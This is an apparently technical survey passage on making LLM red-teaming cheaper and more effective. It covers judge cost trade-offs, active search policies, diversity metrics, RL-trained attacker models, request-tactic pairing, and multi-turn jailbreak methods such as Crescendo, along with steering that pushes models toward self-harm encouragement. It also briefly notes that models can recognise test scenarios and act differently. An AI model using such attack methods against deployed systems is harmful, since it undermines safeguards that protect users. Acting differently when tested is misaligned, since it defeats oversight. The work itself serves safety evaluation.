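If *E* is close to *V* or larger, the expensive judge should label everything. When harm is rare, a cheap judge must be very accurate to be useful. If 1% of responses are harmful, *V* is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. For a judge that answers yes or no, *E* is the rate at which it disagrees with the expensive judge. If the expensive judge costs 20 times as much, a cheap judge is worth using only if it disagrees on fewer than 0.94% of responses, so 98% agreement isn't enough.

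The tester can improve on this by converting the cheap labels into probabilities and using the expensive judge where the cheap one is least reliable. Suppose the cheap judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1.8% of harmless ones. A flagged response is then harmful 31% of the time, and an unflagged one 0.2% of the time. If the tester uses these probabilities but chooses responses for the expensive judge at random, using both judges costs only 4% less than using the expensive judge alone for the same precision. If the tester instead sends the expensive judge every flagged response and a random 14% of the others, weighted to represent the rest, using both costs about half as much as the expensive judge alone.

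Angelopoulos and colleagues reported savings of this size on an easier task, estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. They used a small model as the cheap judge and repeated ratings from a larger one as the expensive judge. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget when they learned its settings from comparisons of other models. The gains were smaller when they learned the settings from the first 200 expensive labels.

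These formulas are not meant for finding positives, where the savings are much larger because the expensive judge can concentrate on flagged responses. If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the same cheap judge flags 258 responses, including 80 of the harmful ones. At 5 cents per cheap label and $1 per expensive one, labelling all the responses with the cheap judge and the flagged ones with the expensive judge costs $758, or about $9.50 per confirmed positive. Using the expensive judge alone would cost $100 per positive. The cheap judge misses the other 20 positives, and the surrogate never receives them as positive training examples unless the expensive judge also labels some unflagged responses.

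The translation between judges may not work for another tested model. When Landesberg and Narayan applied theirs to a model instructed to be unhelpful, it overestimated the average score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest checking each new model with 50 to 200 expensive labels. Responses found by a search may be unusual in a similar way, so the tester should check the translation on those too.

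### A cheaper system as a proxy

Another way to save money is to test a cheaper related system first. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for driving systems and robots in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. For a walking robot, for instance, they used a simulation as the proxy for the physical machine.

The surrogate learns from tests of the target. For each candidate scenario, the program compares the surrogate's predictions with the proxy's results on similar scenarios and corrects the prediction according to how closely the two are related. If they are unrelated, the proxy has no effect. With a correlation of ρ, the correction can reduce the prediction's variance by at most ρ², which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 but only about 2% for 0.15. The program also favours scenarios unlike those already tested, and it chooses them in batches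 of three to five.

The abstract reports up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods, but the usual gain was smaller. On a test of driving plans, about 32% of the chosen scenarios were failures, compared with 22% with random sampling. The proxy's contribution depended on the correlation. On a camera-perception task with a correlation of about 0.5, the failure rate was 24% with the proxy and 17% without it. On the driving plans, where the correlation was about 0.15, the rate was 32% with the proxy and 35% without it, although the failures found with the proxy were slightly more varied.

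The search also found failures that the proxy did not share, such as robot-arm scenes in which the proxy grasped a can but the target did not. Parashar and colleagues report that a competing method missed such cases because it relied on the proxy's failures carrying over to the target.

For a language model, the proxy could be an earlier version or a smaller model from the same family. A tester could run the whole pool through the proxy, then check how well its results correlate with the target's on a few hundred prompts before relying on it. Like a prior learned from earlier models, a proxy can't reveal a weakness that is new in the target, so some of the budget should still go to prompts that the proxy answered harmlessly.

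### When choosing costs more than querying

The policy's own computation also costs money. The main way to reduce this cost is *pruning*, which means skipping candidates that can't have the highest score. In the batch experiments, pruning removed over 98% of the compounds at each step. Pruning is less dependable for MF-ENS. It removed about 99% of candidates when it worked, but at 72% of the steps too many remained, and the program fully scored at most 1,000 of them.

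Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, considered only the nearest neighbours of labelled items. On pools of up to 10 billion images, this cut the computation needed for selection by up to a factor of 1,000, with similar recall. The method's likely weakness is that it might take a long time to reach a group of positives far from every labelled item.

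In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network that avoids most of the ENS calculation. For each item, it uses four numbers: the item's probability, the remaining budget, the total probability of its nearest untried neighbours, and how similar they are to it. During training, the network ran searches on small artificial pools, and ENS supplied the correct choice for each situation that came up.

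On a pool of 6.7 million compounds, of which 0.03% were active, the network took 37 minutes per choice, compared with an estimated ten hours for ENS. It found 39.8 actives in 100 queries, compared with 36.9 for the greedy policy. The difference was larger on a pool of 1.5 million molecules, where the network found 15.5 actives and the greedy policy found 11.2. On the smaller drug pools, where ENS was fast enough to run for comparison, the network found 85.3 actives and ENS found 86.8.

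Whether this much computation is worthwhile depends on the price of a query. Let *q* be the cost of one response and its label, *s* the cost of choosing one query, *L* the lift and *p* the prevalence. Random sampling finds *p*/*q* positives per dollar, and the search finds *Lp*/(*q* + *s*). Random sampling therefore wins when

*q* < *s* / (*L* − 1).

The prevalence cancels out, so rarity alone doesn't justify an elaborate policy. The table shows the lift a search needs to match random sampling per dollar, assuming a computer costs $2 an hour.

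| Time spent choosing | Cost per query chosen | Lift needed, 4-cent query | Lift needed, query with a $2 human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours for each query | $20 | 501 | 10.8 |
| 37 minutes for each query | $1.23 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 37 minutes for a batch of 1,000 | 0.12 cents | 1.03 | 1.001 |

The lift on the large drug pool was about 1,300, so even a policy that took ten hours per choice would have beaten random sampling. Lifts on prompts are much lower. Lee and colleagues' selector reached 13 at best, and at that lift a policy that takes 37 minutes per query does worse than random sampling if a query costs less than about 10 cents. Ranking the pool once and sending the top 1,000 prompts avoids this, because the computation then adds almost nothing to the cost of each query.

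An elaborate policy also has to improve on a simple one by enough to justify its extra computation. On the large drug pool, the network found 8% more actives than the greedy policy. If the greedy choice takes almost no computation, 37 minutes of computation is worth it only when a query costs more than about $16. A laboratory test or an expert's review of a long conversation could realistically cost that much, but a short response with an automatic label could not.

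Setting up a search costs money too. If building the surrogate takes an engineer a day and costs $800, a tester with $1,000 has $200 left for queries, so the search needs a lift of 5 to match random sampling. With a budget of $10,000, the search needs a lift of only 1.09.

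## Finding different failures and searching beyond a fixed pool

The batch policies of the previous section count every positive equally, so they too tend to return many rewordings of a single failure. Training a model on success alone has a similar effect. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model (a language model that writes attack prompts) in three separate runs, with a reward of 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. After 24 updates, the success rate at the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting value. Prompts that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% to 63% of the successes. In two of the runs, the distance rose for the first few updates before it fell, so a short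 trial of either would have missed the decline.

### Diminishing returns

In *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, Quan Nguyen and Roman Garnett change what the policy tries to maximise. They sort positives into categories and make each further find in a category worth less than the one before. If *m*_c is the number of finds in category *c*, the utility is

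*u* = Σ_c *f*(*m*_c),

where *f* rises with every find but flattens out. Their default is *f*(*m*) = ln(1 + *m*), and they also try √*m*. With one query left, the value of item *x* is

Σ_c *p*_c(*x*) · [*f*(*m*_c + 1) − *f*(*m*_c)],

where *p*_c(*x*) is the surrogate's probability that the item is a positive in category *c*.

Suppose a tester has nine finds involving fraud and none involving self-harm. A tenth fraud find adds ln 11 − ln 10, or 0.095. A first self-harm find adds ln 2 − ln 1, or 0.693, so a prompt with a 20% chance of producing one adds 0.139 on average. The tester should try the self-harm prompt even if the fraud prompt is certain to succeed. The two prompts are equally good when the chance of a self-harm find is 14%, or 7% if the fraud prompt has a 50% chance of success.

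| Finds already made in a category | Chance of a first find elsewhere that equals one more certain find here, ln(1 + *m*) | The same, √*m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 41% |
| 4 | 26% | 24% |
| 9 | 14% | 16% |
| 99 | 1.4% | 5.0% |

The tester has to choose the curve, which reflects a preference. Categories can also have different curves, so that a failure involving child safety counts for more than one involving insults.

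#### Looking ahead with several categories

Nguyen and Garnett's policy, *diversity-aware active search* (DAS), follows ENS in treating all the later queries as one batch. ENS can simply add up the probabilities in the batch because every find is worth the same. With diminishing returns, the value of one find depends on how many others in the batch succeed, and averaging over every combination of labels would take too long. DAS therefore applies *f* to the expected number of finds in each category:

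value of batch *X* = Σ_c *f*(*m*_c + the sum of *p*_c(*x*) over the batch).

The formula never underestimates the true expected utility, because *f* rises more slowly as its input grows. For a single item with a 20% chance of a first find, the formula gives ln 1.2, or 0.182, while the true value is 0.139.

DAS builds the batch by repeatedly adding the item that raises this value most, which achieves at least 63% of the highest possible value. Once the batch contains a fraud prompt that is likely to expose a failure, another fraud prompt adds less, so the batch spreads over the categories. DAS scores each candidate by the value of the best batch that could follow it, averaged over the labels the candidate might receive. As with ENS, no fast policy can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

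#### What variety costs

Nguyen and Garnett mixed nine classes of active compound with 100,000 other compounds, so about 2% of the pool was positive. They also searched a pool of scientific papers for those from nine conferences and journals, which made up 31% of the pool. Each search had 500 queries, and the table gives averages over 20 searches.

| Policy | Compounds found | Utility, ln(1 + *m*) | Papers found | Utility, ln(1 + *m*) |
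|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 415 | 13.8 | 459 | 32.5 |
| DAS planning with √*m* | 304 | 21.1 | 448 | 34.7 |
| DAS planning with ln(1 + *m*) | 269 | 23.4 | 434 | 34.5 |

The utilities are easier to interpret as numbers of classes. If ENS had split its 415 compounds evenly among three classes and found none in the other six, it would have scored 14.8, slightly above its actual score. If logarithmic DAS had split its 269 compounds evenly among six classes, it would have scored 23.0. So DAS covered roughly twice as many classes but found 35% fewer compounds. On the papers, where positives were common in every class, it found only 6% fewer positives.

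Planning ahead mattered here too. A greedy policy that maximised the same logarithmic utility one query at a time scored 19.1 on the compounds. A simpler scheme looks for a positive in each category in turn. Its best version scored 19.3 on the compounds and matched DAS on some of the easier pools. A tester with a list of harm categories could reasonably start with this simpler scheme.

### When the categories are unknown

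DAS needs the number of categories before the search starts, and it assumes that each positive belongs to exactly one. A developer's usage policy supplies a list of harms to use as categories, but a response about poisoning a relative for the insurance money falls under at least two of them. An auditor may also be looking for a failure that nobody has named yet.

Categories of harm may not match categories of weakness either. One way of framing a request might get past the safety training for fraud, weapons and harassment, so failures in all three categories would have a single cause. Two fraud failures could also have different causes. Developers need to know the causes to repair the model, but these usually become clear only after someone has studied the failures.

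Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, measure diversity from the similarities between finds, without using categories. The Vendi score behaves like a count of distinct items. For *n* finds, it is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities (each from 0 to 1) divided by *n*. The score is *n* if no two finds have anything in common and 1 if all of them are identical. For 90 copies of one failure and ten unrelated failures, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and ten times 0.01, so the score is 1.7, whereas eleven unrelated failures without copies would score 11. Nguyen and Dieng extended the score to include the quality of each item and used it to guide searches for drugs and materials.

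### What text overlap and embeddings miss

Any such score depends on how the program measures similarity. The two usual measures for prompts are text overlap, such as the Self-BLEU penalty in Bayesian red teaming, and the distance between embeddings. Text overlap can easily miss paraphrases, because a prompt rewritten with synonyms shares few words with the original and counts as new.

Embeddings recognise many synonyms, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that prompts can be far apart in an embedding without differing in attack style or type of risk. *RedTopic* (2025) describes a method that rewards variety in words and sentences but still covers few topics. Across the methods that paper compares, variety in words and sentences is largely unrelated to the success rate, but topic variety falls as the success rate rises, so a tester who watches only the usual scores could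 miss the decline.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier attacker model. Its prompts had a fairly high average embedding distance but were concentrated in a few categories, and many asked how to find out where somebody lives. They propose *categorical distance*, which uses a safety classifier to assign each prompt to a category of harm. The distance between two prompts is 1 if their categories differ and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of pairs that fall in different categories. The average is low when most prompts fall in one category, but 100 copies of one fraud prompt get the same score as 100 different fraud prompts.

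Prompt length also distorts embedding distance. Before training, the average distance between prompts from Tava's attackers was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. Training made the prompts 1.2 to 2.1 times as long, which would have lowered the distance even if the strategies had stayed equally varied. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the attackers kept 68% to 72% of their original diversity instead of 61% to 63%. Tava also counted prompts with a similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates, but paraphrases of one template can easily fall below that cutoff.

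*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* measures how varied the unsafe responses are, using only requests that produced at least two. This helps show whether sampling a prompt again adds anything new, but one weakness can produce many different-looking responses.

The most dependable check is for a person to read a random sample of the finds and group them by apparent cause. A sample of 50 has at least a 92% chance of including an example of any given weakness that accounts for at least 5% of the finds.

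### Prompts written during the search

A fixed pool limits the search to prompts that somebody has already written. Many newer methods have a language model, the *generator*, write prompts during the search. In each round, the program picks a few examples, usually past failures or prompts that a surrogate predicts will fail, and the generator uses them to write a new prompt. The tester queries the tested model with this prompt, and the program then updates the surrogate or its record of which examples have worked. The tester's allocation problem becomes mainly one of choosing which examples and instructions to give the generator.

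#### Choosing the generator's examples

Huang and colleagues tested this approach on the two kinds of reasoning question from their pool experiments. The tested model was again Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions. In one version, the surrogate picked examples from the pool that looked likely to cause failures, and the generator worked out what they had in common and wrote a harder question. The new questions were sometimes too close in subject to the examples, so in another version a bandit rule chose a topic separately, and the generator carried the difficulty over to that topic.

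The table gives the results for 100 questions per run with the untuned embedding. The diversity score combines embedding distance with evenness across topics.

| Guidance for the generator | StrategyQA, failure rate | StrategyQA, diversity | GSM8K, failure rate | GSM8K, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Random topic | 20.0% | 0.71 | 5.3% | 0.73 |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
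| Surrogate's examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| Surrogate's examples, bandit's topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

On the mathematics questions from GSM8K, using the surrogate to choose examples, rather than choosing them at random, raised the failure rate from 6.3% to 27.7% with almost no loss of variety. This comparison is the most informative because only the choice of examples differs.

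On StrategyQA, the surrogate's examples helped, but the version that also set a topic found fewer failures than a generator with no guidance. The gap of 4.3 percentage points may be due to chance. Every rate in the table is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which fits three runs better than the ten the paper reports, and a gap of that size is unremarkable with 300 questions per method.

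The unguided rate of 30.3% also looks unusually high. Four other models, including some weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed between 5% and 21% of the unguided questions of the same kind. When other generators wrote unguided questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it failed at most 15% of them. In both comparisons, guided questions produced far more failures than unguided ones. Gemini 3 Pro's unguided questions had the lowest embedding diversity of any generated set, so it may have happened to concentrate on a kind of question that Gemini 2.5 Flash often fails.

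Generated questions have no answer key, so the experiment graded the tested model against the generator's own answers. The researchers checked 80 questions by hand and found that the generator had answered 90% correctly. On five of the eight it got wrong, the tested model gave the same wrong answer, which the experiment counted as correct. The experiment also counted one correct answer as a failure, so on balance the reported failure rates are slightly too low.

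Generating questions did not produce a higher failure rate than selecting them from the pool. With the same surrogate, selection produced failure rates of 48.0% on StrategyQA and 30.0% on GSM8K. However, the generated failures were more varied, and the generator doesn't run out of questions.

#### Combining requests and tactics

The experiments in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* did concern harmful responses. Zymet, Luo and colleagues started with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 attack tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. They gave an attacker model one request and one tactic, and it wrote a prompt combining them. There are about 670 million such pairs, far too many to try them all.

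Earlier methods combined requests and tactics at random. The adaptive method draws 500 random pairs for each trial, scores them with a small neural network, and tries the pair with the highest score. The scores include random variation that reflects the network's uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling. The network's only inputs are embeddings of the request and the tactic, so a success raises the scores of similar pairs. The researchers ran an exploratory version with a lot of random variation and an aggressive version with little. Each table cell gives the success rate over 10,000 trials and the number of different requests among the successes.

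| Tested model | Random pairs | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2%, 2,408 requests | 36.3%, 3,021 requests | 56.7%, 2,613 requests |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8%, 864 requests | 15.5%, 1,321 requests | 45.0%, 1,052 requests |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3%, 1,763 requests | 24.7%, 2,240 requests | 55.8%, 1,900 requests |

Which version is better depends on whether the tester counts all successes or only the different requests that succeeded. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version had about five times as many successes as random pairing, but they covered only 22% more different requests because each successful request appeared about four times. The exploratory version had 77% more successes than random pairing and covered 53% more different requests. Requests could repeat because the program blocked only the successful pairs, so it could still try the same request with another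 tactic.

Giving the attacker three tactics instead of one eased this trade-off. On Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive version's success rate fell to 37%, but the number of different requests rose to 2,725.

The network's learning also carried over between models. After training on Mistral-7B, the exploratory version succeeded 18.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B without further training, about twice the rate of random pairing. A tester could therefore do much of the training on a model that costs less to query.

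### Making known failures stop paying

Diminishing returns reduce the value a tester assigns to a repeated failure. Yun and colleagues instead discourage repeats by repairing the tested model. They train an attacker model by reinforcement learning and collect the prompts that work. Periodically, they train the tested model to refuse those prompts and reset the attacker to its starting state. Those prompts no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. They run five rounds by default, after which the variety of the prompts stops growing. The repairs added 6% to the training time.

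To compare Active Attacks with the same attacker trained against an unchanging model, the researchers retrained a copy of the tested model on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, while the ordinary attacker's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time. The paper presents this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio is that large mostly because the smaller figure is so close to zero. The results suggest that Active Attacks found nearly all the weaknesses that the ordinary attacker found, plus many others.

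The copies trained on Active Attacks' prompts also responded harmlessly to 99.7% of prompts from all the methods in the comparison, compared with 91.0% for the copies trained on the ordinary attacker's prompts. All four tested models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The method needs access to the tested model's weights or to a service that can train it. A tester should also try the later finds on the original model, because the attacker found them on a repaired copy.

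Retraining the tested model doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Tava also retrained the tested model after every round, but the attacks still became less varied. The attackers' success rate against the retrained model rose from about 4% early on to about 40% at the end, so retraining evidently didn't stop known approaches from working. Unlike Active Attacks, Tava also never reset the attackers. Either difference, or the different training methods, could explain why the results differed.

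Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, leave the tested model alone and change the reward. They train an *investigator*, a model that reads a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt to bring it about. With a plain reward, some investigators learned little more than to ask the tested model to repeat the desired text. The researchers therefore train a series of investigators, and the reward for each new one is

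ln(probability of the desired response) − λ · ln(probability that earlier investigators would write this prompt).

The second term lowers the reward for familiar prompts. In a test on ordinary web text, prompt entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.40 for the first investigator and 1.43 for four investigators combined. The best of several prompts from the four also worked better than the best from the first investigator alone.

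The success rate rose only slightly on other tasks. With 25 attempts at each of 3,600 targets, the first investigator got Llama-3.1-8B to support a common misconception for 83.7% of the targets, and the combination did so for 85.2%. More variety raises the success rate only when a new strategy works on targets where the familiar one fails.

### Auditing from a description

An auditor may start with only a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, and no pool or past failures. BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool, turns a one-sentence description into a set of test scenarios. An auditor model writes the scenarios, plays the user in each conversation and rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the tested model showed the behaviour. It doesn't learn from one conversation to the next. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds two kinds of guidance.

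On the input side, the auditor model reads earlier conversations with their ratings and revises its strategy for the same scenario. On the output side, the program steers the tested model's choice of words. It calculates each word's probability in the normal conversation and again with an added instruction to show the behaviour. The steered score is

ln(normal probability) + β · ln(probability with the instruction),

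and β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose β is 1 and one word has a normal probability of 60% but only 1% with the instruction, while another has 2% and 50%. The products are 0.006 and 0.010, so the steered model prefers the second word by five to three. The program also excludes words whose normal probability is below a set minimum.

Skapars and Manino tested four models with about four billion parameters on eight behaviours, using 100 scenarios for each. With equal computing time, the full method had a higher average rating than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For self-harm encouragement by Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary BLOOM averaged 51% of the maximum rating when it kept the best of eight conversations per scenario. Revising the auditor's strategy raised this to 66%, steering alone raised it to 99.5%, and both together reached 100%. Most of this gain therefore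 came from how the program sampled responses, and relatively little from better choices of what to send.

The ratings also changed which models looked safe. Under ordinary BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B appeared more than 30 percentage points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, including self-harm encouragement, but with the full method the two were equally unsafe.

A steered reply can get a high rating even when the behaviour is rare. The researchers counted how many ordinary replies they needed before the best one matched a single steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this took between 11 and 898 replies, with a median of 48.5. In Qwen3.5-4B, political bias and self-harm encouragement had similar initial rating gaps, but closing them took 63 and 898 replies respectively. The method doesn't correct for the steering to estimate a failure probability, as the importance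 sampling of Angell and colleagues does. It also requires the tested model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### What a search loses without a fixed pool

With a fixed pool, a tester can estimate *recall*, the share of the pool's positives that the search found. If the tester estimates from a random sample that the pool contains about 100 positives, and the search found 60, recall is about 60%. Recall can't be estimated this way for a generator, because it can keep producing new prompts and so there is no fixed total to divide by.

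The failure rate can't substitute for recall, because it depends on the generator as well as the tested model. When Huang and colleagues switched the generator from Gemma 3 27B to GPT-5, the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on guided mathematics questions rose from 18.9% to 35.2%. A low rate after an update also doesn't prove that the tested model has become safer, unless the tester uses the same generator, instructions and examples as before.

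Ecologists use a method for counting animals that can also estimate roughly how many kinds of failure two separate searches both missed. Suppose one search finds 30 kinds, another finds 20, and 12 kinds appear in both. The first search found 12 of the second's 20 kinds, or 60%. If the searches are independent, 30 is about 60% of all the kinds that such searches could find, so the total is about 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 are missing. In practice, both searches tend to find the easy kinds, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Yun and colleagues did a related check by exchanging attacks between two methods, which shows whether each method missed what the other found.

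A generator that searches for failures can also drift towards requests that no user would make. Li and colleagues add a term to their objective that favours fluent text, but a fluent prompt can still describe a situation that never arises in real use. Skapars and Manino warn that an auditor model's scenarios can be artificial enough for a capable model to recognise the test and behave differently. The audit also misses any scenario that the auditor model doesn't generate. Skapars and Manino suggest starting from real users' messages and running conversations of ten or more turns.

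Before reporting a failure found with a generated prompt, a tester should repeat the prompt many times under the product's normal settings, without any steering, and try plain rewordings of it. A developer with usage logs can also find real messages that resemble the prompt and sample the tested model's responses to them to estimate how often it fails on requests that people actually make.

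## Measuring the gain over random sampling

The value of a search that finds 50 harmful responses depends on how many the tester would have found for the same money by choosing prompts at random. This comparison is easy to get wrong, because a padded prompt pool, a smaller budget for the rival method or an unreliable judge can make a search look several times better than it is.

### Four measures of a search

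If a search uses *B* queries to find *F* of the *M* positives in a pool of *N* prompts, its lift is (*F*/*B*) / (*M*/*N*) and its *recall at budget B* is *F*/*M*. Recall equals lift multiplied by *B*/*N*, so for a given pool and budget, either can be calculated from the other. In a pool of 10,000 prompts with 100 positives, a search that finds 40 of them with 500 queries has a lift of 8 and a recall of 40%.

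The number of *queries to the first failure* matters to a tester who needs only one example. Random sampling takes (*N* + 1)/(*M* + 1) queries on average, or 99 in this pool. The standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so a few runs give only a rough estimate. For example, Huang and colleagues reported an average of 9.3 queries for their random runs on StrategyQA, although the failure rate implies about 5.8.

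A *discovery curve* plots the number of positives found against the number of queries. The *area under the curve*, divided by the budget, is the number of positives a tester can expect to find if the search is equally likely to stop at any point. Suppose one policy finds 10 positives in every 100 queries. Another explores first, and its running total after each hundred is 2, 5, 20, 40 and 60. The steady policy has the higher average over those five points (30 against 25.4) but the lower final total (50 against 60). A tester who is sure of completing all 500 queries should compare the final totals, because the area penalises a nonmyopic policy for exploring early.

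### The ceiling on lift

When the budget exceeds the number of positives, the highest possible lift is *N*/*B*, as in the opening example of 500 queries and 100 positives. If *B* is no larger than *M*, a perfect policy succeeds with every query, and its lift is 1/(*M*/*N*). Therefore

maximum lift = the smaller of 1/prevalence and 1/(fraction of the pool queried).

Chemists call lift the "enrichment factor", and *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* describes the same limit for drug searches. To account for this limit, *ES-Screen* reports relative enrichment, the number of active compounds found as a percentage of the maximum possible at that cutoff. Both measures help in judging Broadwater and Broadwater's rankings of prompts with no failures so far.

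| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures in the pool | 790 of 4,923 (16.0%) | 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) |
| 1/prevalence | 6.2 | 26 |
| 1/(fraction of the pool queried) | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum lift | 6.2 | 10 |
| Lift achieved | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Finds, out of the most possible | 201 of 493 (41%) | 40 of 214 (19%) |
| The same share under random choice | 16% | 10% |

The Qwen ranking achieved 29% of the possible improvement over random choice and the Gemma ranking 10%, a wider gap than it appears from their lifts. The ceilings are slightly too high because the outcome depends partly on chance, which no ranking can predict. For example, a prompt with a 0.5% failure probability per sample has only a 53% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 150 samples.

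Lift is hard to interpret without its ceiling, because both depend on how the tester built the pool. Suppose a search finds 50 of the 100 positives in the example pool with its 500 queries, for a lift of 10. If the tester adds 90,000 recipe requests that the surrogate gives low scores from the start, the same 50 finds have a lift of 100. The ceiling also rises from 20 to 200, so the search still achieves half of it.

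The ceiling can hide a good ranking too. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, point out that presumed inactives outnumber actives by only about 61 to 1 in DUD-E, a common drug benchmark, while a practical screen needs an enrichment of around 1,000. They use Bayes' theorem to turn the ratio round:

lift = share of known positives above the cutoff / share of random items above the cutoff.

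A tester could use this formula before making any new queries. If the cutoff for the top 1% of a pool also admits 60 of 200 failures known from earlier tests, the estimated lift is 30%/1%, or 30. The estimate is only good if the known failures resemble the undiscovered ones and the surrogate hasn't trained on them or on close copies. Brocidiacono and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour model outperformed every more complex method on their new benchmark, and they suspect that its training data included compounds similar to those in the benchmark.

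### Equal budgets

Researchers often test each red-teaming method with its own budget. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*MT-JailBench*, 2026) measured how much this matters for multi-turn attacks. They ran five methods on 159 harmful requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the tested model. They then limited every method to 10 interactions, with no restarts.

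The table shows the success rates of two of the methods. Crescendo gradually steers a conversation towards the harmful request. XTeaming prepares several strategies and can switch to another if one fails and start again.

| Tested model | Crescendo, original budget | XTeaming, original budget | Crescendo, equal budget | XTeaming, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.7% |
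| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 56.6% | 24.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.3% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% | 76.6% | 57.9% | 45.3% |

With the original budgets, XTeaming led on all four models by 14 to 33 percentage points. With equal budgets, it led only on GPT-5, by 7 points. The difference between two of these rates has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Crescendo is clearly ahead only on Llama-3-8B. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose by five points when its budget shrank, which gives an idea of the noise. Much of XTeaming's original advantage therefore came from searching more. That still matters if real attackers have time to search as much, but it doesn't make XTeaming more efficient.

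A comparison at equal budget should count everything a search uses, including the queries that train the surrogate, the calls to any model that writes prompts, and the judging.

### Baselines that don't adapt

An adaptive search can beat random sampling even if adapting to results added little, because a single fixed ranking might have done nearly as well. A stronger baseline is to label a random sample once, train a surrogate on it and send the prompts it ranks highest. Suppose a tester labels 200 random prompts from the example pool and finds two positives, then sends the 300 highest-ranked prompts and finds 30 more. That is 32 positives in 500 queries, a lift of 6.4 over random sampling. An adaptive search that finds 40 positives in 500 queries has a lift of 8, but it finds only 25% more than the fixed ranking.

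The gap can be much larger. In Jiang's drug searches, the greedy policy easily beat a ranking trained on ten times as many random labels. The same may be true for some pools of prompts and not others, so it has to be checked for each pool. Running the baseline takes little work when the tester has stored results.

### Replaying stored results

Policies that involve chance need many runs, which would be expensive on a live model. The tester can instead label a pool once, store the results and replay the searches offline. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did this well in their airline study. In each of 30 replays, they shuffled every scenario's recorded trials and gave all the policies the same order, so no policy could score better by drawing easier responses.

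The tester then analyses the difference between two policies within each replay. If the average difference over *R* replays is *d* and its standard deviation is *s*, the test statistic is

*t* = *d* / (*s*/√*R*),

and with 30 replays, a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Pairing the runs helps because some replays are lucky for every policy. Suppose each policy's number of finds has a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 14.1. If paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 6.3, and the tester needs only a fifth as many replays for the same precision.

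Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used this test to check whether their main policy benefited from four scenario features that also determine the impact score. At 50 trials, the version with those features scored 1.4 points more on average, with a standard deviation of 7.58. That gives *t* = 1.4 / (7.58/√30), or about 1.0, which is too small to show a clear benefit.

With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Even after correction, a low p-value doesn't show that a difference is large enough to matter. At 700 trials, their policy scored 2.6 points less than a simple rule, with a corrected p-value of about one in a million, but the gap was only 0.24% of the score. With enough replays, any real difference will become significant, however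 small. All the replays also reuse the same recorded responses, so they can't show whether a result would hold for other scenarios or another tested model.

### Adaptive against static testing

Replay doesn't work for a search that writes its own prompts, because no stored results exist for them. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive red teaming live with sending benchmark prompts unchanged. In CART, one model writes a prompt, the tested model responds and a judge model scores the response. Thompson sampling uses the results to help choose the next risk category, and the writing model is given a record of recent rounds. With starting collections of 76, 760 and 3,254 cases, every tested model with a baseline failed more often under adaptive testing than under static testing.

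The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the adaptive runs also had a capable model rewriting the prompts. A third set of runs, in which the same model rewrites randomly chosen cases without seeing any results, would show how much the feedback contributed. An adaptive round also takes about three model calls, while a static test takes two, so if all calls use the same amount of compute, 1,000 adaptive rounds use as much as 1,500 static tests. The researchers report no confidence intervals or paired seeds and present the gaps as descriptive.

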